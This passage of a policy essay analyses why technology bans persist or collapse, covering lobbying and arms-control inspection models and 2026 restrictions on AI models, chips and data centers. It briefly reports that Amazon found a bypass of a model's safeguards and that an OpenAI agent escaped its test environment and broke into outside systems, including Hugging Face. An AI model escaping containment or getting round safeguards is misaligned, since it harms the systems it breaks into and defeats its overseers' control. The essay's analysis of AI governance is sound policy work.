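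In their model, the makers of an old technology pay politicians to burden its successor with regulation. Buyers choose the new technology if

d × (price of the old ÷ price of the new)^α > 1,

where d measures how much more productive the new technology is, and α is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of the technology. Suppose that α is ½, each technology costs 10 to make, and regulation adds 5 to the cost of the new one. If d is 1.2, the left side is 1.2 × √(10/15) = 0.98, so buyers stay with the old technology and the lobby's money was well spent. If d is 1.5, the result is 1.22. Buyers switch at once, and no lobby would bother to pay.

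If d is 1.2 and the cost of making the new technology falls from 10 to 8, the left side becomes 1.2 × √(10/13) = 1.05, and buyers switch despite the regulation. Every barrier in the model eventually fails, but only because Comin and Hobijn assume that costs fall far enough. They assume this because they think real barriers never last forever, so the model isn't evidence that bans always fail.

Comin and Hobijn couldn't observe lobbying directly, so they looked for its likely effects. Politicians are easier to win over where courts are weak, soldiers rule, elections matter little or the legislature answers to nobody. If lobbying matters, these conditions should do most to slow technologies that were only somewhat better than their predecessors, such as the telephone after the telegraph. They should do less to slow a technology like the telegraph, which cut the time to send a page from Chicago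 to New York from ten days to five minutes. The data fit this pattern. In the working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2005) attributed about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close predecessor had spread to this effect.

That is a very large effect, and there are reasons to discount it. The result for courts disappears in several of the paper's own checks. Controlling for fixed differences between countries cuts the effects of democracy and military rule by about half and makes them much less statistically significant, though the result for legislatures holds up. The method also attributes any other reason that bad institutions especially harm replacement technologies to lobbies.

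Their account also gives workers little role. They class computers and industrial robots as having no close predecessor to defend, so their model predicts no serious lobby against them, but Indian insurance clerks fought computers for years.

A similar problem affects one of their historical examples. Comin and Hobijn (2006) attribute China's slow start with railways to the owners of junks, and to officials who profited from shipping tribute rice by canal. At the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 kilometers of track, and Spain had about thirteen times as much. The boat owners did have an interest in blocking railways, but Shen Baozhen tore up the Woosung line because foreigners had built it by deception. Both explanations could be true, and track length can't distinguish between them.

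### Why rivals seldom agree on a ban

Every ban in the table was imposed by a single government or a group of friendly ones. Rivals could remove the most common pressure on a ban by adopting it together, since neither would then lose business or power to the other. The closest examples of such agreements come from arms control, and there are few of them.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think that the fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, but an inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

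In their model, a deal holds only if the state that might cheat expects to lose more than it gains:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and k is what the program costs. G is how much better off a state is if its program succeeds than if it is punished. S is the total the deal saves both sides, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for keeping it. (This is not the S in the survival formula.) τ is the chance that monitoring catches a program that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period.

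Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 0.2, G is 12, S is 2 and δ is 0.95. The right side is 0.94 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so inspectors must have at least a 44% chance of catching a cheat. If the inspected state believes that inspections with more than a 30% chance would show its rival where to strike, no deal is possible. If it can safely allow 60%, any chance between 44% and 60% will work.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal by inspecting more, however tempting it was to cheat.

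Iraq is the clearest real case of a government resisting inspections because it feared what they would reveal. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore failed to reassure other governments, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors.

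Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's arming in two centuries. They chose the settings, so the figure doesn't show that their explanation covers 40% of arms control failures. Other scholars blame domestic politics, especially hawks who reject any treaty. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks win these arguments because the other country won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy doubters. That is plausible, but hawks may also demand strict inspections because they know the other country will refuse.

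Political scientists have since extended the theory to technologies that have civilian uses. They ask whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two versions look alike, and they learn more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Military version easy to recognize | Military version looks civilian |
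|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties with few obstacles | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, tanks: treaties that rely on spying or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s: almost no treaties |

Missiles became easier to limit once the Soviet Union's military program was easier to tell apart from its space program. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for war. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space center. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries signed a treaty.

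The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, and they had no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Talks failed twice more in the 1980s.

A general purpose technology belongs in the bottom row by definition, and often in the right-hand column too. The evidence for such technologies is indirect, because the study classifies 24 kinds of weapon and excludes electricity, communications and manufacturing methods. It excludes them partly because states had little to gain from limiting them together. That may be enough to explain the lack of treaties without any theory of inspection.

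Rivals can agree to ban the use of a technology even when they can't check whether the other side has it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. Nobody had to inspect factories to detect a gas attack, because soldiers would notice it, though only after the gas had reached them.

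## How have governments restricted AI models so far?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that left AI companies free to release new models without permission. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to withdraw its two strongest models. Other governments have blocked a chatbot for a few weeks, required AI services to register, or limited the chips and buildings that AI needs.

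### A voluntary review

Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the order on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reports that the draft included a mandatory 90-day review before a model's release, though Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes it as a voluntary reporting system.

The version he signed, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review that companies could choose to join. Agencies would develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to "trusted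 partners", whom officials would help to choose. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorized a mandatory license for releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and would not cover any developer that declined to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's review periods and partner lists.

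### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding unknown flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. It gave Mythos to 12 companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers got similar tools. On 9 June it released two new versions. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went only to selected organizations. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards against helping hackers, and anyone could use it.

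Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way around some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject. He then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and added that other companies' models worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

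The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that night and kept its older models running.

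### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers he relied on. The first, which the department had never used before, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

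It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreign user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but the model stays on those computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing a technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it reveals the technology itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department did not already have it.

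The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model by using it. In a process called distillation, a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that people can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules let companies share that version with foreigners in the United States. That comparison is weaker if distillation is much cheaper than working out source code. Even then, a limit on bulk copying would have dealt with the problem without cutting off a Canadian who used Fable to draft contracts.

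Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are information, which the government has less power to restrict. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic a week later, before the courts could settle the matter. Daniel Bernstein had made a similar argument against the encryption controls, and the government eased those before the courts could settle the matter too.

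### Anthropic's objections and the terms of release

Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that it had found other public models could do what the weakness allowed. It also argued that nobody yet knew how to make a model that users could never trick, so the government's standard would stop every company from releasing new ones. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create that power in law, with an open process based on technical facts.

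Anthropic had an interest in this dispute, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said other companies' models were not a threat because none was as capable as Mythos. That doesn't fully answer Anthropic's point, because a bypass that only allowed what weaker models could already do didn't give anyone Mythos's more advanced abilities. But officials who had just learned of one way past the safeguards could reasonably fear there were others.

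The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let approved organizations, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it dropped the license requirement for both models, and access began returning the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back.

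Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The company promised to let officials test its strongest models and their safeguards before release and to provide computing power for government research. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organizations in July.

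### Why the government acted

The reason given in Lutnick's letter was that China, Russia or another hostile country might use the models for military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

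People outside the government have offered other explanations.

- A Chinese-linked group may already have used the bypass. Semafor reported that officials suspected this, according to Fortune (2026), but could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised it.
- Officials may have lost trust in how Anthropic shared Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies one of the newcomers as South Korea's largest mobile operator, which officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom denies any such link, and Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked.
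- The administration may have been punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declaring the company a supply chain risk.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the truth about the government's motive may never come out, and *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) calls the question largely beside the point. But the motive matters for predicting what the government will do next, and the way the controls ended is some evidence of it. If officials had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, they would probably have demanded something about military contracts, and none of the published conditions mentions them.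 The dispute may still explain why they gave the company only 90 minutes.

Concern about who had access to Mythos fits the evidence better. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. When the government eased the restrictions, it first allowed Mythos 5 to go to organizations it had approved, then lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic fixed the bypass. Amazon's report probably prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

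Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, denied in July that the order came from a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, but that other agencies had not reviewed it.

The order's focus on foreigners is weak evidence of a sovereignty motive. Congress has never passed a law that lets the government recall a dangerous AI model, so the nearest thing officials had was export law, which works by restricting foreigners. If they had wanted only to keep the models from hostile countries, they would have had no reason to cut off British and Canadian researchers at Anthropic.

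### Allies look for alternatives

Foreign politicians reacted within hours. Rennolds (2026), in *'Wake-up call'*, collected responses from politicians in Britain, France and the Netherlands, nearly all of whom concluded that their country needed its own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that relied on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never good to have only one option.

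The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Austria asked the EU to consider hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (The News International, 2026).

This wish for independence predated the order, as the EU had launched a program to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models could serve as a backup for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to worry the administration. Still, the episode gave supporters of homegrown AI their best example so far. Four months later, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the episode's effect on European demand for homegrown AI.

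The encryption controls give some reason to take this seriously, because foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers who could not get it from Americans. But a few good programmers could write an encryption program, while building a leading AI model takes billions of dollars in chips.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while the controls were still in force. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give it only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

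OpenAI said it had agreed to the government's request, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, so it was not a ban. In that respect it resembles the 1974 pause on gene splicing, but the government had just shown what it could do to an AI company. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

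The administration finished the framework for that process in early August, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026), but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while developers of open-source models were mostly left out. Groups on the left and right asked for its release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September, but the pages revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

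In October the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Open questions included which models it covered and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

The case for calling it licensing rests mostly on what officials have said and done. One told Axios in June that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Companies also know that the Commerce Department can stop a release with a private letter. Section 3(c) of the executive order gives them little protection, because it says only that Section 3 creates no licensing power and doesn't limit the department's powers under export law.

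The argument against calling the review a license requirement is that no published rule forbids a company to release a model without it. The question would become clearer if a company skipped the review and the government let the release go ahead. Until then, the largest developers have good reason to act as if they need a license, and smaller ones can't read the rules they would have to follow.

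California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Users had been asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day, after its regulator had written to xAI twice and concluded that the company was relying too much on users to report abuse. The Philippines soon blocked it too. Britain and the EU opened investigations but left the service running.

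X then restricted the editing of images of real people. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had sent a letter describing its new safeguards. Indonesian officials said they would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

Both countries routinely block pornography, so public morality may have played some part. But the blocks ended when X limited what people could do with photographs of others, which suggests the main concern was consent. These blocks are the closest match to Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, but they ended sooner, probably because limiting one feature took less work than answering the Italian regulator's list of demands.

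### China's register of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules also require generative AI output to uphold "core socialist values". The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies that don't serve the public in mainland China are exempt, so a factory can use an unregistered model internally.

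The register extends China's internet filter to AI. Foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT are unavailable in China partly because of the filter, but American companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in July 2024, and Anthropic prohibits people in China from using its products.

### Chips

In October 2022, the United States stopped companies from selling advanced AI chips to China without a license. Officials said China's military could use them. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed weaker chips that fell just under the limit, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover them. Nvidia then produced an even weaker chip, the H20.

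The controls have only partly worked. DeepSeek trained the model behind its 2025 chatbot on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers supplied China with between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips in 2024. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money.

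Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting time on advanced chips in a data center abroad, because using a computer remotely does not count as exporting it. The Anthropic order also raised the question of whether remote use counts as an export. If the Commerce Department were right that a foreigner who uses a model has received an export, it might be able to stop foreigners from renting chips too.

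In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect, saying it "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later it restricted two models by private letter. These restrictions were tighter than the rule's, which would not have applied to foreigners who only used a model.

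The controls on chips for China have loosened as well. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. In July it said it would allow them again, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no entities to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

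A government that only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese army would not allow their sale in exchange for a share of the price. In July 2025, Lutnick also argued that selling China enough chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Like the original motive for the restrictions, this one concerns sovereignty, but it is a reason to sell more chips rather than fewer. Chinese officials seem to have understood his argument, because they soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

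### Votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

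None of these reasons concerns what AI models can do. A resident who votes against a data center can still use a chatbot that runs in another state, and the company can look for another town. The German towns that banned ribbon looms lost sales and work when rivals adopted the machine, but a town that turns away a data center gives up mostly tax revenue, because a finished data center employs few people. Towns can therefore keep these limits for a long time, and if enough of them do, companies will have trouble finding places to build.

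### Form and motive

The table applies the three-part test for motives to each measure.

| Measure | Form | Stated reason | Who pressed for it | What ended or eased it | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Access denial, which became a ban on two products | Use by foreign military intelligence | Amazon and other companies; the NSA | Anthropic's new filter and promises, after 18 days | Safety, with some sovereignty |
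| GPT-5.6 limits | Voluntary, at the government's request | Security | Two White House offices | Officials dropped the request after 12 days | Safety |
| Review framework | Voluntary on paper, close to licensing in practice | Hacking | Security officials | Still in use | Safety |
| Grok blocks | Ban on one product | Sexual images of real people | National regulators | X's changes, after 12 and 22 days | Privacy |
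| China's register | Licensing | Security and socialist values | The internet regulator | In force | Sovereignty |
| Chip export controls | Access denial | China's military | Security officials | Looser since 2025, partly for a share of sales | Sovereignty |
| Data center votes | Local limits on building | Bills, water and pollution | Residents | Too recent to tell | Local costs |

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) classifies the Anthropic order as an export ban, which is legally correct. But Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so for 18 days the order had the same effect as Italy's order against ChatGPT. It also ended in much the same way, with changes that a supplier could make in a few weeks.

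The data center votes do not fit the four motives well. Air pollution is a safety concern, but voters who worry about their electricity bills do not want to pay for somebody else's computers. Britain's county representatives made much the same complaint about cars and the cost of road repairs in 1896.

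## What does the record predict for frontier AI?

The restrictions on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok all applied to products that companies had already built, and all ended within a month. Congress is now considering bills that could also limit how companies build the next models. How long such limits would last depends on practical features such as how easily people can copy the technology and how much a rival can gain by ignoring the rules. AI shares some of these features with uranium enrichment, which governments have controlled fairly well, and others with encryption, which they have not controlled well.

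### Uranium and software

Enriching uranium raises the share that can sustain a chain reaction from less than 1% in natural uranium to about 4% for most power stations or about 90% for a bomb. Enrichment takes a factory full of centrifuges, whereas anyone can copy an encryption program.

| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to a rival who ignores a ban | Large, mainly military | Software sales | Military and economic, possibly very large |
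| Producers | Fewer than twenty countries | Anyone who can program | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Visible inputs | Uranium and large plants | None | Chips and data centers for training; little for running a model |
| Copying | Hard, even with the designs | Trivial | Trivial for a finished model |
| Substitutes | Other fuels for electricity; plutonium for bombs | Equally good foreign programs | Existing models, for most users |
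| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Little that the public noticed | Hacking incidents |

Training is the part of frontier AI that resembles uranium enrichment. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. A few factories make nearly all high-end chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, so a government that wants to stop a training run knows roughly where to look.

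A finished model is more like encryption software. A few chips can run it, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked within hours only because the weights were on Anthropic's own computers, and it would have achieved almost nothing if the company had published them.

Even when nuclear designs leaked, the technology spread slowly. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, but Pakistan then needed years to build a working plant. Anyone who stole an AI model's weights could start using them almost at once.

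*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports two limits to comparing chips with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent, and it could defeat controls on chips altogether.

A limit on training stronger AI models would be easier to keep if existing models stayed available as substitutes, because lawyers and programmers would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. Nuclear bans also held best in countries with few reactors to shut down. But a government that fears a rival's army will get a better model could not rely on existing models as a substitute.

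### The case that limits will not last

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI that can do most human work would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to more than 30% a year. They give this about even odds of happening by 2100. They also consider the objection that governments might prevent it by restricting AI, and judge that unlikely.

Their main reason is how much a country could gain from advanced AI. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One bans advanced AI and grows by 3% a year, and the other allows it and grows by 30%. After five years the second economy is 3.2 times as large as the first. Graubünden kept its car ban for 25 years while its resorts lost guests to their neighbors, but few governments could ignore a gap that large for even five years. The same AI could also strengthen the second country's army, so each government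 would suspect the others of cheating on a ban.

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect training to need less computing power over time. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five to nine years. The human brain shows that human-level thinking is possible with far less energy and data than today's models use. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that enforcing a limit could eventually take surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

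Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear power. As historical evidence, they cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machines and skilled workers in the country.

Both precedents support restraint more than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Britain's laws eventually failed, but nobody knows how long they held back its rivals before that. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that governments could probably police very large training runs "for some time". Someone who wants five extra years to make AI safer could agree with that and with their claim that regulation won't hold growth down for several decades.

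Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* focuses on the people who lose from new technology. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, asked the city's ruler to act against printing, which he thought corrupted young girls and impoverished scribes. The ruler ignored him. The Luddites never had more than a few thousand active members, in a country with up to a million textile workers. Most people gained from cheap books and cloth, so the losers had few allies.

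The essay concedes that AI may be different, because it threatens lawyers, doctors and accountants, who have far more influence over politics and the press than croppers had. It still predicts that they will lose, because clients who pay less for a contract have little reason to defend junior lawyers.

This fits the record of bans that protect jobs. The record is much weaker evidence about bans motivated by safety, because the essay's examples are mostly people who feared for their morals or their income, and we can't tell from famous failures how often opposition fails. Weavers were outnumbered by people who gained from the new machines. Voters who fear a reactor or an AI model are not outnumbered in the same way, because the people who gain from it also face the danger. The essay concludes that the more labor a technology could save, the more likely it is to meet serious barriers, while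 Erdil and Besiroglu argue that larger gains make barriers harder to keep. Both can be true, in which case very capable AI would bring more attempts at a ban and more pressure to abandon each one.

### The case that they can

The main historical evidence for restraint is Matthijs Maas's collection of abandoned technologies, especially nuclear weapons programs. Maas has also written about arms control for military AI. Hatz counts him among the scholars who conclude from nuclear history that shared norms, openness between governments and networks of experts can partly compensate when inspectors can't verify a limit.

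Nuclear history also suggests that rivals are more likely to accept a formal limit when they are close to parity. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In a work Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a treaty preserving one country's lead in AI will look just as unfair to its rivals. If so, China is more likely to accept limits when it has nearly caught up, which is also when American companies will most fear being overtaken.

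Scher and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for such a treaty, and *The Closing Window* examines their proposed cap on training. Countries would track chips from the factory so that new ones went only to monitored data centers. Devices on the chips would check for forbidden training. Each country would let the others verify these controls.

The plan has the features that made earlier bans last. It controls the visible input, leaves existing models as a substitute, and binds both rivals, so neither loses business to the other. Its weak point is inspection. Armies use AI chips too, and a government that lets a rival inspect a military data center may reveal more than the number of chips. Coe and Vaynman think this problem makes arms control rare.

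*The Closing Window* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But inspecting a data center could expose more than inspecting a missile silo, because the same data center may serve both a hospital and an air force. Designing checks that reveal less seems more promising. Of the two works in Hatz's review that recommend this, one argues that checks on chips could make AI limits about as easy to verify as nuclear ones, and the other argues that governments should make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. If neither approach works, *The Closing Window* suggests, countries could unplug their chips and let rivals confirm it. They would then also lose the use of existing models, which would make the ban far more expensive to keep.

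### How governments could lose the option

A government that sees no need for limits now may want them later and find that it can't impose them. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could cause this, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

| Kind of problem | Examples | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of chips | Smuggling; hidden government stockpiles; new chip factories in many countries | Difficult, though they could repair faulty monitoring |
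| Training gets easier | Better algorithms; training spread across many small clusters | Almost impossible for better algorithms, difficult for the rest |
| A dangerous model exists | Someone trains it, leaks it, or lets it run and copy itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; refusal of inspections | Difficult for dependence, easier for the others |

Better algorithms matter most because no one can make people forget them. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, a hundredfold fall takes a little over four years, and at the fastest, less than fourteen months. These rates are faster than the older figures Erdil and Besiroglu used. The treaty would therefore have to tighten any limit on training regularly and also restrict research into better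 algorithms.

Even if a developer agrees to delete a dangerous model, the developer can't prove to another country that no copy survives, because training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips. Governments would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, instead of a few large ones that could train it.

The more a country relies on a technology, the more exceptions it makes to a ban, as Belgium did with its nuclear reactors. The same would be true of frontier AI, and AI companies would also have more money to lobby with.

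Chip smuggling is already a political issue. At hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known.

Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI. The ratings are his judgments, not measurements. The definition of a dangerous model is also very broad and includes any model that someone could modify into a dangerous one or use to help develop one, so it is hard to say which of today's leading models would be safe to publish.

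The paper's advice is more modest than its warnings, and none of it would stop anyone from training a model. It recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, encourage companies to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and make developers report what their models can do. These steps are worth taking even if the chance of needing a ban is small, because no one, including Barnett, can say when a ban will stop being possible.

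### What Congress is considering

An accident brought the issue to Congress. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The company admitted responsibility on 21 July, and by 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

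Two months later the Senate had several proposals, including a call by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, but no date for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, demanding binding standards set by the government and asking Congress not to override strong state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

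The three most substantive current bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
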